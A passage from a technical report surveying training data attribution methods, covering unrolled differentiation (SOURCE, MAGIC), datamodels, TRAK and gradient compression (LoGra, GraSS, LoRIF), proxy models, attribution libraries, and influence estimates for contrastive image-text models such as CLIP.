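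Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this approach in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) explain what it means in practice, using the example of a text about quantum computing that a language model sees early in training. The text loses influence if many similar texts follow, because the model learns the same things from them, but keeps its influence if none do. An ordinary influence function gives two copies of a text the same score regardless of when each appears in training.

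Wang and colleagues combine an example's gradient with the factors from all later training steps into one stored vector, so estimating its influence on a new query takes only an inner product. They applied this to Pythia-410M, a text model, trained on 1 per cent of a large corpus. Examples had high influence for a very short period at the start of training, low influence for a long stretch, and gradually higher influence towards the end. Selecting good batches only in the opening period, which was less than 4 per cent of the run, gave about half the improvement of selecting them throughout.

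### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Exact unrolling has to keep or recompute the model's parameters at every training step. As of 2024, the largest model anyone had applied it to had about 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. That paper introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs fewer computing resources.

SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. If a segment has K steps, the long product of factors then reduces to two simple functions of the curvature σ in each direction:

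- An effect from before the segment shrinks by the factor exp(−ηKσ).
- A pull that acts during the segment moves the parameters by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ times its size.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, an earlier effect practically disappears in a direction with curvature 2, while 90 per cent of it survives where the curvature is 0.01. Pulls of size 1 within the segment move the parameters by 0.5 and 9.5 in those two directions, and by 10 where the curvature is zero. Damping with λ = 0.1 gave similar movements for the same curvatures, because SOURCE with one segment is roughly a damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK). Damping is stronger in shorter runs because the parameters have had less time to move in flat directions.

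The experiments used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions on one checkpoint, or three times in a variant that averages the parameters within each segment. The experiments covered regression, image classification and text, with models of up to 120 million parameters. With checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. When each method averaged over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

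SOURCE's advantage is clearest where influence functions are less reliable. In networks trained for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did better than both. SOURCE can also score examples from an early training stage separately, which it did successfully for image classifiers trained on one dataset and then another. LLaVA is trained in two such stages, first on image captions and then on instructions, so in principle SOURCE could trace an answer back to the captions.

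### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly, for models far larger than earlier exact methods could handle. They also change the question slightly. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the method predicts what this particular model would have done with different data, and seed noise disappears. The computation works like this:

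1. Train the model once, saving some checkpoints.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters.
3. Go backwards through training. At each step, calculate how the query's loss depends on the weight of each example in that batch, and how it depends on the model's state before the step.
4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

The backward pass needs the model's state at every training step, including Adam's averages. An algorithm called REPLAY avoids storing every state. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to score training data for robots, describes REPLAY as rebuilding each missing state by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. For T steps, this takes on the order of T log T extra steps, and the number of states in memory grows only with log T.

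Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a text model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods were no better than chance. MAGIC predicted the sizes of the effects correctly as well as their order.

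These scores are not comparable with most LDS figures, which come from removing half the data and averaging over seeds. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average behaviour of retrained models, so a test on one fixed seed favours MAGIC. The derivative is also accurate only near the full dataset, and MAGIC's LDS falls as the removed share grows towards 20 per cent. Selecting a fifth of LLaVA-665K would mean removing 80 per cent, a much larger share.

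Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as long as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs barely grows. At the same ratio, LLaVA-1.5's 20-hour instruction tuning would take 60 to 100 hours per query on its eight-GPU machine. The average loss over a whole validation set counts as one query, so ten benchmarks would take 25 to 42 days, which is long but feasible for a well-funded group.

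*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Ilyas, tries to share computation among queries. One backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries, and the SPELL algorithm chooses combinations from which it can estimate the individual scores. These estimates were much less accurate than scores computed with a separate pass for each query. For 500 queries on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the data removed, separate passes had an LDS of 0.91, while SPELL reached 0.45 with 100 passes and 0.34 with 50. On a small text model, the corresponding figures were 0.995, 0.55 and 0.39.

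MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not cause a large change in the derivative. Many standard training routines fail this requirement. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed and measure influence only over the later ones. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) has already applied the underlying technique to a multimodal model, using it to choose pretraining data for CLIP.

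### Where the errors come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far unrolling estimates that follow every training step differ from the truth, and why. The researchers removed single examples from single steps, reran the rest of training exactly as before, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. Errors could come from a formula that does not match the training procedure, from the linear approximation, or from hardware and rounding, but the errors from hardware and rounding were small.

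The biggest mismatch was the optimizer. Existing unrolling formulas assumed plain gradient descent (SGD) even for models trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows a change through the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages, which takes about three times as much computation and memory. The rank correlations with actual removal were:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
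|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When the team trained the digit classifiers with SGD instead, the SGD formula was more accurate, so the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer.

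The remaining error came mostly from the straight-line approximation. It grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal, because each step adds error. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digit classifiers. The researchers also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On the same classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors.

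The Llama results probably overstate how well the method works. That run lasted only 64 steps (512 examples in batches of eight), but its learning rate was scheduled to warm up over 100 steps, so it never reached the values in the table. Instruction tuning on 665,000 examples takes far more steps, so the errors have longer to accumulate.

For data selection, the influence formula should match the optimizer and not estimate effects too many steps ahead. Deng and colleagues scored candidates during training by their estimated effect K steps later and kept the best-scoring part of each batch. A larger K captures more of an example's later effect but also adds more error. On the digit data, the best K was 5, 10 and 25 for learning rates of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, so K should be tuned together with the learning rate.

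They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2-1B on the better-scoring half of a text instruction dataset. Selecting during training with the AdamW formula and K = 2 gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 1.89. Scoring everything after a complete run and then retraining gave 1.96 with the AdamW formula and 2.15 with TracIn. Selecting after a complete run can be competitive when the learning rate is small or the run is short. The comparison did not include a randomly chosen half, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improves on random selection. None of the models handled both images and text.

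## Retraining on random subsets, and compressing gradients to avoid it

Influence functions and trajectory methods both use derivatives to estimate what retraining would do. A third approach retrains the model many times on random subsets of the data and uses the results to estimate how much each example matters. It needs no assumptions about curvature or the optimizer but takes an enormous amount of computation. TRAK, the best-known shortcut, compresses each example's gradient into a short vector, and a lot of later work is aimed at making these vectors smaller or quicker to compute.

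### Datamodels: learning influence from retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat attribution as an ordinary prediction problem. For a given query, they try to predict the output of a newly trained model from a list of the examples it trained on:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, each with the same share of the examples, such as half.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
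3. Record each model's output on the query. For classifiers, this is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class.
4. Fit the linear rule w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼbⱼ to these outputs, where bⱼ is 1 if example j was in the subset and 0 if it was not.

The weight wⱼ is the influence score of example j, roughly the average difference in output between models that trained on the example and models that did not. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty makes sense because any one prediction probably depends on a small part of the training data.

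On new random subsets, the linear rule's predicted outputs had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average outputs of actual models. This is surprising, because the rule ignores what the examples contain and how they interact. The weights also predicted the effects of more targeted changes. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4 per cent of the data) was enough to make newly trained models misclassify the test image.

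To get these results, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. In total, they trained about four million models, including those for other subset sizes and for a second dataset, of satellite images. Each model trained on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, so a machine with eight could train 40,000 a day. Answering a new query only requires running the existing models on it and fitting another rule.

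Half of LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning takes about ten hours on an eight-GPU machine, so 300,000 such runs would take about 340 years. For large models, datamodels are mainly useful as a standard of comparison. Park and colleagues describe them as an "oracle" for the LDS because datamodels learn directly from the kind of retraining that the LDS measures.

### TRAK, step by step

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, needs a handful of trained models instead of thousands. Park and colleagues start from logistic regression, where a standard formula estimates the effect of removing an example. They then approximate the neural network by a logistic regression so that the formula applies:

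1. Choose an output that is close to linear in the parameters. For a classifier, this is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Near the trained parameters θ*, replace it with the straight-line approximation f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*). The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so the network becomes a logistic regression in which each example's input is its own gradient.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector φ(z) of k numbers. Park and colleagues mostly used between 4,000 and 20,000.
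3. Compute the score of z on the query z′ as (1 − p) φ(z′)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z). Here Φ is the matrix whose rows are the short vectors of all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer on z.
4. Do this for several models, each trained on a different random subset, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With an amount of 1, scores of 3, 0.4 and −2 become 2, 0 and −1.

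The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian in an influence function, but it is only k × k and is easy to invert. The factor 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.01 when p = 0.99, lowers the score of examples that the model already fits well. The full logistic regression formula also divides by 1 − h, the leverage correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins later applied to influence functions. Park and colleagues omitted this correction because it had little effect in their tests.

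Averaging over models reduces the effect of the random seed. Using a different subset for each model also helps with duplicates, since some subsets will contain only one of two copies. The final step improved the scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes, where a prediction probably depends on more of the data.

The table compares TRAK with datamodels on three image tasks and one text task (QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question). The times are for a single A100.

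| Data | TRAK: models | TRAK: minutes | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models | Datamodels: minutes | Datamodels: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (cats and dogs) | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

In every row of the table, TRAK had a higher LDS than datamodels and was 125 to 275 times faster. Datamodels can overtake TRAK when fitted to more trained models, so the table only shows which method does better with limited compute. The two methods' scores for individual examples also differ considerably. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between them was only 0.26 with 100 TRAK models, although TracIn and influence functions had correlations with datamodels close to zero.

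TRAK was a large advance in 2023, and it also works on CLIP with a suitable output function. Newer methods such as SOURCE have reached higher LDS values, but random projection is still standard.

### Why random projection preserves inner products

Many influence methods compare examples by taking inner products of their gradients. Compressed gradients are good enough for this if they give nearly the same inner products, even though the originals can't be reconstructed from them.

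Take two gradients u and v, and a list r of random signs, +1 or −1, with one sign for each parameter. Multiplying r·u by r·v gives

(r·u)(r·v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢrⱼuᵢvⱼ

The first sum is the inner product of u and v, because rᵢ² is 1. The second averages to zero, because rᵢrⱼ is as likely to be −1 as +1. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (1, 0) have an inner product of 3. The signs (+1, +1) give 7 × 1 = 7, and the signs (+1, −1) give −1 × 1 = −1. The other two combinations of signs give the same two values, so the average is 3.

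A single list of signs gives a very noisy estimate. Random projection averages the estimates from k lists, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For gradients scaled to length 1, the typical error with 5,120 lists is about 0.014, however many entries the original gradients had. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the distances between all n vectors in a dataset can be preserved to within a factor of 1 ± ε with k growing only in proportion to (log n)/ε².

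An error of 0.014 is small compared with a cosine similarity of 0.5. But it is more than ten times the standard deviation of the scores when Wu and colleagues scored LLaVA-665K for the benchmark VQAv2, which was only 0.0013. Each of these scores is an average over many queries, which also reduces the projection error, so the scores are not simply noise. Still, the order of examples with nearly equal scores may depend partly on the random matrix.

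Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) note in *GraSS* that the lemma does not fully justify methods like TRAK, which put the inverse of a projected curvature matrix between the two gradients. Projection also works for these methods in experiments, but not always as the lemma would suggest. Park and colleagues found that increasing k first raised TRAK's LDS and then lowered it, even though more dimensions preserve inner products better.

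Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, suggest why projection can help. Damping reduces the contribution of directions with little curvature, and projecting onto fewer dimensions also limits how many directions contribute. TRAK's formula has no damping term, so it may benefit from some compression.

### Storing the gradients of LLaVA-665K

At two bytes per number, one gradient for LLaVA-1.5's 338.7 million LoRA parameters takes 677 megabytes, and all 665,000 gradients take about 450 terabytes. Training every weight instead would raise the total to nearly 10 petabytes. If a random projection shortens each gradient to 5,120 numbers, the whole set needs about 7 gigabytes. Wu and colleagues report a total of 103 gigabytes for ICONS, which is much more than this estimate but still fits on an ordinary laptop.

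With these dimensions, the random matrix has 1.7 trillion entries, which would take about 3.5 terabytes to store at two bytes each. Park and colleagues avoid storing it by generating the entries on demand from a pseudo-random formula.

Once the short vectors are on disk, answering a query takes one new gradient and 665,000 inner products. Each set of vectors is valid for only one checkpoint, so TracIn with four checkpoints needs four sets, and a developer who changes the model has to compute the gradients again.

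### LoGra: projecting before multiplying

Ordinary random projection computes the full gradient and then shrinks it, whereas LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, computes the smaller gradient directly. Like K-FAC, it uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient for each token is the product of the layer's input activations a and its output gradient s. LoGra projects a and s separately, multiplies the two shorter vectors, and sums the products over the tokens.

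For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shortening both a and s to 64 numbers compresses the gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two small projection matrices have about half a million entries in total, while a single matrix acting on the full gradient would have 69 billion. Choe and colleagues estimate that this method needs 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

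In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, and a billion tokens of web text, LoGra's stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Scoring ran about 6,500 times faster than with EK-FAC, which has to recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries. For 256 queries, EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 GPU-hours and LoGra would take under two. LoGra also needs about 60 GPU-hours to build the gradient store first, so its advantage is greatest when there are many queries.

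In retraining tests on three small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. It was more accurate than TRAK on the two image classifiers, but the text model had no TRAK comparison. Later tests on GPT-2 showed that how much accuracy LoGra loses depends heavily on the size of the compressed gradient.

### GraSS: discarding most of the gradient

GraSS, a method by Hu and colleagues, speeds up the compression with two operations that take little compute. It first keeps a random selection of the gradient's entries and discards the rest. It then adds each remaining entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen position in a shorter vector. This sparse projection processes each entry only once, while a full random matrix combines every entry with every output. A variant for linear layers, FactGraSS, makes the random selection from a and s before multiplying them, so it also avoids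 computing the full gradient.

The next table gives the LDS for three models, with compression time in brackets. The usual projection is a fast version of TRAK's projection for the first two models and LoGra for GPT-2. For GPT-2, the GraSS column refers to FactGraSS.

| Model | Usual projection | GraSS | Random selection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images of cats and dogs | 0.475 (82 s) | 0.455 (0.4 s) | 0.424 (0.1 s) |
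| Music Transformer, piano music | 0.401 (270 s) | 0.341 (2.7 s) | 0.147 (0.5 s) |
| GPT-2, text | 0.234 (22 s) | 0.236 (6.3 s) | 0.239 (5.6 s) |

On GPT-2, keeping random gradient entries did as well as any other compression method, and Hu and colleagues say the reason remains largely unexplored. On the music model, however, the same method lost almost two-thirds of the LDS. A compression method that works on text may therefore do much worse on other kinds of data, and anyone who applies it to a multimodal model should test it there.

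### LoRIF: small factors of a larger projection

*LoRIF*, first released in January 2026, compresses LoGra's output further. For each layer, LoGra's compressed gradient is a small matrix, such as 64 × 64. LoRIF approximates this matrix by the product of one column and one row, which means storing 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, found with a truncated singular value decomposition, so the full matrix never has to fit in memory.

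Both steps lose information. The idea is to spend part of the savings on a larger projection, which loses less. In tests on GPT-2, quadrupling the projection size raised the LDS more than storing four columns and rows instead of one, and it used less space. The main results for 487 queries on that model, as given in *LoRIF*, were:

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
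| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 | 211 s |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 | 26 s |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 | 16 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 | 3 s |

A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes. EK-FAC needs little storage because it keeps only the curvature and recomputes the gradients. It is also the most accurate method in the table. LoGra, which compresses the gradients, has an LDS about a fifth lower than EK-FAC's at LoGra's largest size and nearly two-thirds lower at its smallest.

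The widely quoted storage saving of up to 20 times comes from OLMo-3-7B, a text model with 7 billion parameters. LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB, with a slightly lower tail-patch score (0.495 compared with 0.546). The tail-patch test trains the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises. With 647 GiB, LoRIF scored 0.986. On Apertus-70B, it scored 0.262 with 334 GiB, compared with LoGra's 0.177 with 1,815 GiB.

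Tail-patch takes far less computation than retraining, but it measures only the immediate effect of a training step, which later steps may undo. The evidence from retraining is limited to GPT-2. On a small task with 1,024 examples, LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with measured leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGra.

### Scoring with a cheaper proxy model

All these methods still compute a gradient for every training example, and this now takes most of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed gradients about 2.6 times as fast as LoGra, but building the whole store of compressed gradients was only about 17 per cent faster. The remaining option is to compute the gradients on a model that needs less compute, known as a proxy, and use the resulting influence scores for the model of interest.

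The proxy can be an unfinished version of the same model. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, TRAK had an LDS of 0.308 with models trained for 25 epochs and 0.265 with models stopped after ten. Replacing 100 independent models with 100 checkpoints from five training runs lowered the LDS only from 0.355 to 0.329. ICONS uses this type of proxy, taking its gradients from a LoRA model trained on a random 5 per cent of the data.

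A smaller model can also stand in for a larger one. Xia and colleagues used LESS to select text data with Llama-2-7B, then trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the selection, which worked better than training them on random data. A proxy may be the only choice for closed commercial models, because outsiders cannot compute their gradients. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that proxies can be useful here, and that even models not trained on the dataset gave informative scores on a range of tasks.

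Small proxies can be misleading, though. In Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example, a theme that was apparent in the largest model's scores was missing from the smallest model's. Proxies are probably least reliable for skills that only the larger model has. Selecting useful data is also an easier test than explaining one particular answer, because many different subsets can train a good model.

### What software now makes routine

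Until recently, most of these methods existed only as research code. *dattri* (2024) collected many of them in one library with a common set of benchmarks, though mostly for small models. Two libraries from 2026 extend this to large language models.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the research group EleutherAI that can build a store of compressed gradients on disk and look up the most influential examples for each new query. For a fixed set of queries, it can instead pass through the training data once and save only the scores, which needs very little disk space and no compression. It also supports LoRA and can run the retraining for an LDS test.

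Bergson includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, a method that stores projected gradients much as LoGra does. Quirke and colleagues compared these three methods and EK-FAC on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. They took the training setup from the MAGIC paper, which may explain part of MAGIC's lead. They recommend using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows, and switching to stored gradients when there are many queries.

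They also tested MAGIC on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is unusually large for a retraining test. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset related to hazardous biology, and scored each token's influence on a biosecurity benchmark. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the benchmark loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

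The other library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is easier to add to existing code because it collects each example's gradient during ordinary training, without changes to the training loop. For each layer and operation, it estimates whether multiplying a and s into a full gradient or keeping them separate takes less computation. Keeping them separate saves memory when the example is short. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, that means fewer than 2,048 tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for an image.

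On average, dattri-LLM ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs. On GPT-2, its version of the AdamW formula from Deng and colleagues was faster than MAGIC and had a slightly higher rank correlation with leave-one-out effects (0.845 versus 0.833). That training run had only 16 steps (512 sequences in batches of 32), so errors had little time to build up.

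Both teams experimented on text-only models. The language model inside a vision-language model has the same kinds of layers, so much of the software should work there too, but the accuracy figures may differ.

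## Models that match images with text

The influence formulas in the previous sections assume that the training loss is a sum with one term per example, so removing an example means deleting its term. This assumption holds for vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5, but not for contrastive models such as CLIP, where the loss on each image-text pair depends on the other pairs in its batch.

### Where a pair appears in the loss

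Number the pairs in a batch from 1 to N. Let Sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, divided by a temperature τ. The model converts these similarities into two sets of probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ) and qᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of choosing caption j for image i, and qᵢⱼ is the probability of choosing image i for caption j. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the best match. The contrastive loss for the batch is

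L = − Σᵢ (log pᵢᵢ + log qᵢᵢ)

Pair n is the correct match in two terms, log pₙₙ and log qₙₙ. It is a wrong match in all the others, because its caption adds exp(Sᵢₙ) to the denominator of pᵢᵢ and its image adds exp(Sₙᵢ) to the denominator of qᵢᵢ. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, deleting the two terms where the pair is the correct match would still leave it as a wrong match in the other 65,534.

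For example, suppose image 1 shows a cat, and the values of exp(S) are 6 for its own caption, 3 for a caption about a kitten and 1 for a caption about a bus. Then p₁₁ is 0.6 and −log p₁₁ is 0.51. Removing the kitten pair would lower −log p₁₁ to 0.15, while removing the bus pair would lower it only to 0.41. The kitten pair is a hard negative, a wrong match that the model easily confuses with the right one. Without it the task is easier, but the model may learn less about telling cats from kittens.

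### A classification task for each pair

Park and colleagues adapted TRAK, their method based on compressed gradients, by treating each pair as two classification problems: choosing the caption for an image, and choosing the image for a caption. The output that TRAK works with is then the sum of the log-odds of the correct answers to the two problems:

fᵢ = log(pᵢᵢ / (1 − pᵢᵢ)) + log(qᵢᵢ / (1 − qᵢᵢ))

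The rest of the algorithm stays the same. But a training pair's score uses only the gradient of that pair's own output, so it covers only the pair's role as a correct match. In the example, the kitten pair's score leaves out its role as a difficult wrong match for the cat.

TRAK still did well in the MS COCO removal test described earlier, where removing its top-scored pairs weakened the target's image-caption link far more than removing the nearest neighbours did. Removing TracIn's top-scored pairs had no significant effect. The researchers averaged ten training runs for each of 100 targets, so the differences are unlikely to be seed noise. However, the test covers only the top-scored pairs. It doesn't show whether TRAK's scores predict the effects of removing random subsets, which is what the LDS measures, or how much accuracy TRAK loses by ignoring wrong matches.

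### Separating the two roles

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduced ECIF, the extended influence function for contrastive loss, which has a term for each role:

Posₙ = − log pₙₙ − log qₙₙ

Negₙ = Σᵢ≠ₙ (pᵢₙ + qₙᵢ)

The first is the pair's own loss. The second adds up the probability that the model wrongly gives to caption n for other images, and to image n for other captions. In this report's sign convention, the influence score is

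∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇Posₙ + ∇Negₙ)

The derivation of the second term multiplies pair n's contribution to every other pair's denominator by a factor ζ. At ζ = 1 the loss is unchanged, and at ζ = 0 the pair no longer acts as a wrong match. The derivative of −log pᵢᵢ with respect to ζ, at ζ = 1, is pᵢₙ. For the cat image, the derivative is 0.3 for the kitten caption and 0.1 for the bus caption.

The paper prints these fractions as 1/pᵢₙ instead of pᵢₙ. This would reverse the sign of the second term's gradient and give the most weight to pairs the model rarely confuses. The error also appears in the paper's algorithm, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

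ECIF also keeps the batches fixed. Most training runs reshuffle the batches on every pass through the data, and another pair would take the removed pair's place.

The experiments fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on small classification datasets. To test whether ECIF could find mismatched pairs, the researchers gave wrong labels to 10 to 30 per cent of the training images. The eight pairs that ECIF ranked as most harmful were all mislabelled. With 30 per cent wrong labels, eight random picks would all be mislabelled only about once in 15,000 tries, so ECIF can find mislabelled pairs. But the paper gives no detection rate, and eight examples cannot show how many wrong labels ECIF misses.

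A more practical test used ANIMAL-10N, a dataset of easily confused animals in which about 6 per cent of the labels are wrong. Retraining without the pairs that ECIF scored as harmful gave over 10 per cent higher accuracy than retraining without random pairs, as long as less than 40 per cent of the data was removed. ECIF also did better than the CLIP score, a common filtering method based on the cosine similarity between an image and its caption.

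The evidence that ECIF can replace retraining is weaker. When the researchers removed a random tenth of Food101, a set of food photographs, adjusting the parameters with ECIF gave an accuracy of 84.87 per cent and retraining gave 84.93. However, retraining without the most valuable tenth gave 84.80, and retraining without the most harmful tenth gave 84.83. Accuracy hardly depended on which examples were missing, so even a poor estimate would have come close to the retrained model's accuracy.

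### Comparing the loss with and without a pair

Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, avoid deriving a separate formula for each loss. They start from the general definition in robust statistics, which treats the trained parameters as a function of the data distribution. If θ(P) stands for the parameters that result from training on distribution P, the influence of a small shift towards another distribution Q is

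lim (ε → 0) [θ((1 − ε)P + εQ) − θ(P)] / ε

This definition does not require one loss term per example. But working out the limit for a particular loss can be difficult, so the Versatile Influence Function, or VIF, compares two complete datasets instead. P is the full training set D, and Q is the same set without example n. Up to a constant factor, the score is

∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇[L(θ; D) − L(θ; D without n)]

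Both losses use the existing parameters, so the model doesn't need to be retrained, and standard software can compute the gradient of their difference. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for each example, every term except n's cancels in the difference, leaving the ordinary influence function.

For the contrastive loss with fixed batches, the difference is Posₙ plus −log(1 − pᵢₙ) and −log(1 − qₙᵢ) for every other pair i. ECIF's second term is a linear approximation of these logarithms. The table compares the logarithm with its approximation for a single wrong match.

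| Probability of the wrong match | ECIF (corrected) | ECIF (as printed) | Exact change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.30 |

The approximation is good for easy negatives but understates the effect of hard ones. At a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the exact term is ten times that of ECIF's term.

Deng and colleagues tested VIF on only one contrastive task, and not on CLIP. The task used a small model of Zachary's karate club, a social network with 34 members, and they removed one member at a time. VIF's estimates correlated with the results of retraining at 0.407. Two rounds of retraining with different seeds correlated at only 0.419, so VIF did about as well as the noise in retraining allowed. On two ranking tasks, VIF's correlations were 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.999 between retraining rounds, so some of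 the error there came from the method. VIF was less than twice as fast as retraining on the karate club task, but over a thousand times faster on a large survival-analysis dataset.

Scaling VIF to CLIP would be hard because each pair's score requires a gradient that passes through every other pair in the batch. Computing the scores directly for a batch of 32,768 pairs would take 32,768 such gradients, while ordinary training takes one.

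### Scoring pairs without gradients

Developers who filter web data for CLIP training usually rely on the CLIP score, which is quick to compute. The score works well for detecting mismatched captions but less well for identifying the most useful pairs. In *InfCLIP*, Ki and Chung (2026) sorted the 3 million pairs of the CC3M dataset by CLIP score and trained models on successive tenths. The best models were trained on pairs from the middle of the ranking. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were trivial or redundant.

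InfCLIP borrows the idea of comparing gradients but never computes any. It starts from the inner product of two gradients, those of pᵢᵢ + qᵢᵢ for a training pair i and of the same quantity for a target pair t. It then replaces the encoders' gradients with the vectors that the encoders produce. If u is an image vector and v a caption vector, the result is a sum of four products, the first of which is

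pᵢᵢ pₜₜ (uᵢ · uₜ)(v̄ᵢ · v̄ₜ), where v̄ᵢ = vᵢ − Σₖ pᵢₖ vₖ

The other three have the same structure, with different combinations of original and centred vectors. A training pair scores highly if its caption fits its image (pᵢᵢ), the image resembles the target (uᵢ · uₜ), and the caption differs from the average caption the model predicts for that image, in a direction that matches the target (v̄ᵢ · v̄ₜ).

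The vectors come from an existing CLIP model, the teacher, which is separate from the model to be trained. A fully trained teacher often gives a pᵢᵢ so close to 1 that v̄ᵢ almost vanishes, so Ki and Chung raise the temperature from 0.01 to 0.1 for scoring. Their targets are 1,000 averaged pairs, one for each class of ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. Each training pair is scored against every target and keeps its highest score. Once the teacher has produced the vectors, scoring all of CC3M takes about half a minute on one GPU.

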